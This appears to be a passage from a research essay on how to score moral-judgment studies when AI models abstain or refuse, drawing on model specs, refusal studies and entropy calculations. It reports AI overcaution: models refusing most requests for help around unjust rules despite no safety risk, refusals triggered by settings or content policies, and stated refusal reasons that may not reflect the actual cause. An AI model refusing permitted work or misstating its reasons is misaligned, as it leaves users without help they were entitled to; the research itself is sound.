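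Answers that pass this test support the splitting rule, though not necessarily equal shares. With GPT-4o's threshold of 77%, a model that was 75% confident in "wrong" would abstain slightly more often than not. Dividing its abstentions equally between the verdicts would give those abstentions an entropy of 1 bit, while dividing them three to one, to match its confidence, would give 0.811 bits. The verdicts the model gives when it can't abstain are therefore a better guide to the shares than an even split, provided they stay the same when the researcher changes the format of the question.

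### What developers ask for

A developer may want its models to stay out of moral disputes for reasons unrelated to moral uncertainty. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wanted its models to behave, listed protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. A model that condemns one side of a bitter controversy could cause such harm even if it has good reasons for its verdict.

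OpenAI has since updated the document. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the October 2026 version follows five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. It also aims to help models use good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. These broad values don't settle whether a model should give a verdict on the lie to the dying friend. A user who asks for an opinion presumably wants one, but a harsh verdict could hurt someone who is grieving.

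Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Contested moral questions are such cases. Guidelines can show that a developer had a reason to discourage verdicts, but only experiments can show whether training or a content filter prevented one.

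### Refusals that depend on settings and cues

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* contains the clearest sign that refusals can have a cause other than moral doubt. With extended reasoning switched off or set to low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the two veterinary dilemmas in 471 to 479 of 480 trials. With a fixed reasoning budget, it refused in none of 480. The model had also begun to refuse these dilemmas between two rounds of data collection. A content rule that applies only under some settings explains these results better than doubt does. Extra reasoning might resolve real doubt, but it is unlikely to do so in every trial, and doubt wouldn't explain why the refusals began partway through the study.

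The study also reversed the wording of the veterinary questions so that "yes" supported the opposite action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time under both wordings, as expected if the topic triggered the refusal regardless of the verdict. Excluding refusals is safest in that case. The evidence is limited, however, because a model that always refuses cannot refuse one wording more often than the other. Its refusals also leave no verdicts from which to compute entropy.

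Small changes in how a prompt presents the same information can also affect whether a model abstains. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) tested nine models on questions and dilemmas involving people's demographic identity, with cues given either directly or as puzzles. Gemma 2 9B, an older small model, abstained on 99.2% of the yes-or-no questions when the cues were direct, but on no more than 3.4% when they were puzzles. It apparently reacted more to the explicit mention of identity than to the underlying question.

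Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, abstaining on none of the dilemmas when the cues were direct but on 9.4% of those with the hardest puzzles. These figures include replies that didn't use one of the permitted answers, so trouble with the puzzles may explain the increase better than moral caution does. Six of the other models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, abstained on at most 0.4% of the items in any version.

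### Refusing to help while taking a side

Some refusals contain a moral judgment. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were deeply unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, even when helping posed no separate safety risk. In 57.5% of cases, the models engaged with the reasons against the rule but still declined to help.

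These models refused to act, which is different from refusing to judge. A reply might include both a judgment that a rule is unjust and a refusal to help anyone break it. In a study of whether the rule is unjust, that reply contains a verdict, but a coder who looks only for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would miss it. The result shows that refusal doesn't imply indecision, but it can't show how often models refuse when a user asks only for a moral opinion.

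Models often give moral reasons for refusing harmful requests. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), about 70% of the rationales were ethical, while 23% of refusals gave no reason. Dropping "I won't help, because this would hurt your sister" as missing data would discard a moral judgment against the request, whereas dropping "I can't help with that" would not. Refusals without a reason made up 92% of GPT-4o's refusals but were much less common among most of the newer models, so dropping all refusals may lose more information from a newer model than from an older one.

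### Different kinds of refusal inside a model

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared the internal activity of three small open models during refusals over safety, missing information and lack of ability. Refusals based on safety or content policy resembled one another, while refusals over missing information or ability formed a separate group. This supports coding a request for a missing fact separately from a policy refusal.

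When the researchers strengthened the activity associated with any one kind of refusal, the models also refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Which activity they strengthened mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it expressed confusion, cited a policy or said the task was impossible. A model can therefore give a plausible reason for a refusal that the researchers caused, so a coder shouldn't treat the stated reason as proof of the cause.

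The experiments didn't cover answers that summarize both sides of a moral question. Such an answer may involve the same internal activity as a refusal, or the model may be following the usual form of an essay on ethics. Nobody can tell which from studies of harmful or unanswerable requests.

### Confidence of 8 out of 10, but no verdict

The audit of trolley problems in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* used 31 prompts that each set five lives against one. The prompts varied either the means of diverting the trolley or the identity of the people on the tracks. The researchers kept one reply to each prompt. The model recommended intervening in 19 replies and doing nothing in one, and it gave no definite recommendation in the other 11. It also rated its confidence out of 10 in every reply.

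Of the 11 replies without a verdict, seven had a confidence rating of 8, one had 7 and three had 6. A rating of 8 without a verdict seems to fit a model that favors one side and has learned not to state it. However, the rating could instead describe confidence in the argument the reply has just summarized, or in the claim that there is no single right answer. It may also be little more than habit, because all 31 ratings were between 6 and 9.

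The confidence ratings also offer some evidence of indecision. All 20 replies with a verdict had a rating of 8 or 9, with an average of 8.45. The 11 replies without a verdict averaged 7.36 and included every rating below 8. The difference is small, and so is the sample, with only one reply per prompt, but it suggests that the 11 replies don't all have the same cause.

The identity of the people seemed to affect whether the model gave a verdict. It gave none on seven of the 16 prompts that varied identity and on four of the 15 that varied the mechanism. It declined to choose in both prompts about religious faith, with a confidence of 8 each time, but chose in both prompts about rival sports fans, with a confidence of 9. The researchers suggest that training may have taught the model to avoid choosing between some social groups, or that words about identity may lead it to give less committed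 answers for other reasons, but they say they can't separate these explanations with their data. Repeating each prompt many times would show whether the model always withholds a verdict on religion or only sometimes.

### How often models decline

Published rates vary so widely that no single figure describes how often current models give no verdict. The tasks differ, and some studies count refusals to help instead of refusals to judge.

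| Task | Source | Share without a verdict, or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choices involving demographic identity | *Moral Safety in LLMs* | At most 0.4% for six of nine models; up to 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Moral dilemmas in several question formats | *Decomposing Yes-No Bias* | 4.30%, mostly on two dilemmas |
| Free-form replies to trolley problems | *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation* | 11 of 31 (35%), from one small model |
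| Requests to get round indefensible rules | Pattison and Manuali | 75.4% |
| Harmful requests | *You Shouldn't Have Asked* | 79% |

Only the trolley figure comes from moral questions that a model could answer freely, and the model tested dates from 2024. The low rates at the top of the table come from prompts that asked for a choice or a rating, so they are a poor guide to how often the same models would tell a user "it depends". None of the figures covers a model released after August 2026, so a researcher who needs a current rate would need to measure it with the study's own questions.

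### Matching the rule to the cause

The table shows how the entropy of the ten answers about the dying friend depends on why four of them gave no verdict.

| Cause | Rule that fits | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The question left out a fact that would settle the verdict | Own category | 1.361 bits |
| The model was undecided | Splitting, using the model's lean if the researcher can measure it | 0.881 bits with equal shares |
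| A policy blocked the topic, whatever the verdict | Exclusion | 0.650 bits |
| A policy blocked one verdict more than the other | None; report a range | 0.469 to 1 bit |

The evidence that refusals reflect a policy is strongest when they appear or disappear with a change of settings, as they did for the veterinary dilemmas. Missing facts are a good explanation for an "it depends" if the model names a fact and settles on a verdict once it is given that fact. Indecision is a plausible explanation for summaries of both sides, but the best evidence that low confidence causes abstention still comes from factual questions.

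The answers without a verdict in one sample can also have different causes. Suppose that two of the four named a fact that would settle the verdict, one came from indecision, and one was a refusal caused by a policy on the topic. Keeping the first two as their own category, splitting the undecided answer equally between "wrong" and "not wrong", and dropping the refusal leaves nine answers: 5.5 for "wrong", 1.5 for "not wrong" and two without a verdict. Their entropy is 1.347 bits, which is close to the 1.361 bits under the own-category rule only by coincidence.

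Researchers can rarely assign causes this precisely, because adding a fact or changing a setting shows how the model responds to a question over many trials, but not why it wrote a particular answer. A mixed calculation like this one is therefore best used as a check on the simpler rules and reported with the number of answers assigned to each cause.
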